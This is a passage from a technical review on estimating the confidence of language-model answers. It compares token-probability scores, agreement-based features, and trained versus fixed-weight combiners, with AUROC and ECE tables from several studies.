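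| GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.732 | 0.696 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 0.713 | 0.781 | 0.748 | 0.625 |

The GPT models have a clear advantage on mathematics and SimpleQA but not on HotpotQA or DROP. Moving from GPT-4o to Gemini Pro on SimpleQA almost reproduces the earlier example in which likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.55. Gemini Pro's six token-probability scores on SimpleQA all had an ECE of 0.46. This equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if every score were close to 1. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning pushes nearly all the probability onto one token, and that reasoning reduces this effect only for some providers' models.

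Agreement may transfer better between models. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, tested this with a logistic regression on 11 features, nearly all of them measures of agreement. Some came from repeated sampling, and others from changing the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it or reordering its sentences. The researchers trained the regression on 1,000 graded answers from one model and applied it to other models' answers to questions from the same dataset. The table gives average AUROCs over TriviaQA, SQuAD, CoQA and Natural Questions.

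| Model that gave the answers | Best single signal | Combiner trained on the same model | Combiner trained on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

A combiner trained on another model beat the best single signal in 45 of 48 cases, tied in two and lost in one. Its average gain was 0.05, compared with 0.07 for a combiner trained on the same model. On a given dataset, the same features tended to have the largest weights for every model. On SQuAD, for instance, agreement after reordering the sentences had the largest weight for all four models. This suggests that the strength of an agreement signal depends more on the questions than on the model.

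There are two reasons for caution. First, Pedapati and colleagues graded answers by word overlap and also used word overlap in half of their features, so the combiner may have learned some of the grader's mistakes, which would also transfer between models. Their prompts asked for answers of fewer than five words, which should limit this problem. Second, on news summaries by BART, a small summarization model, the combiner did worse than one of its features, the word overlap between samples, even when they had trained it on BART.

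### Fixed or trained weights

Fixed weights aren't fitted to data, so an unsuitable dataset can't distort them. The strongest evidence for them is still the plain average tested by Del and colleagues, which ranked first on all 17 tasks. Bakman and colleagues provide some further support. When they excluded the two signals that need their own training, the plain average of the 17 standardized signals had a mean PRR of 0.69 over four settings, against 0.67 for a linear model fitted on 100 answers and 0.66 for the best single signal.

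Fixed rules do worse when the signals differ greatly in strength. With Gemini Pro on OpenR1-Math, the version of CoCoA that Chauhan and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.72, at least 0.14 below the best combiner trained on the other mathematics dataset. The 23 wins in 28 transfers indicate that what a trained combiner learns usually carries over to similar questions. But Chauhan and colleagues did not test a plain average of standardized signals, which would have been a stronger baseline than CoCoA.

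Training a combiner on several datasets makes it less dependent on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GAIA, a set of difficult tasks for agents that need planning and tools. Combiners trained on a single dataset or group of related tasks had an AUROC of about 0.62 and an ECE of about 0.26 there. Training on seven datasets other than GAIA improved these figures to 0.647 and 0.118. Training on GAIA itself gave a better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.686, but slightly worse calibration, with an ECE of 0.142.
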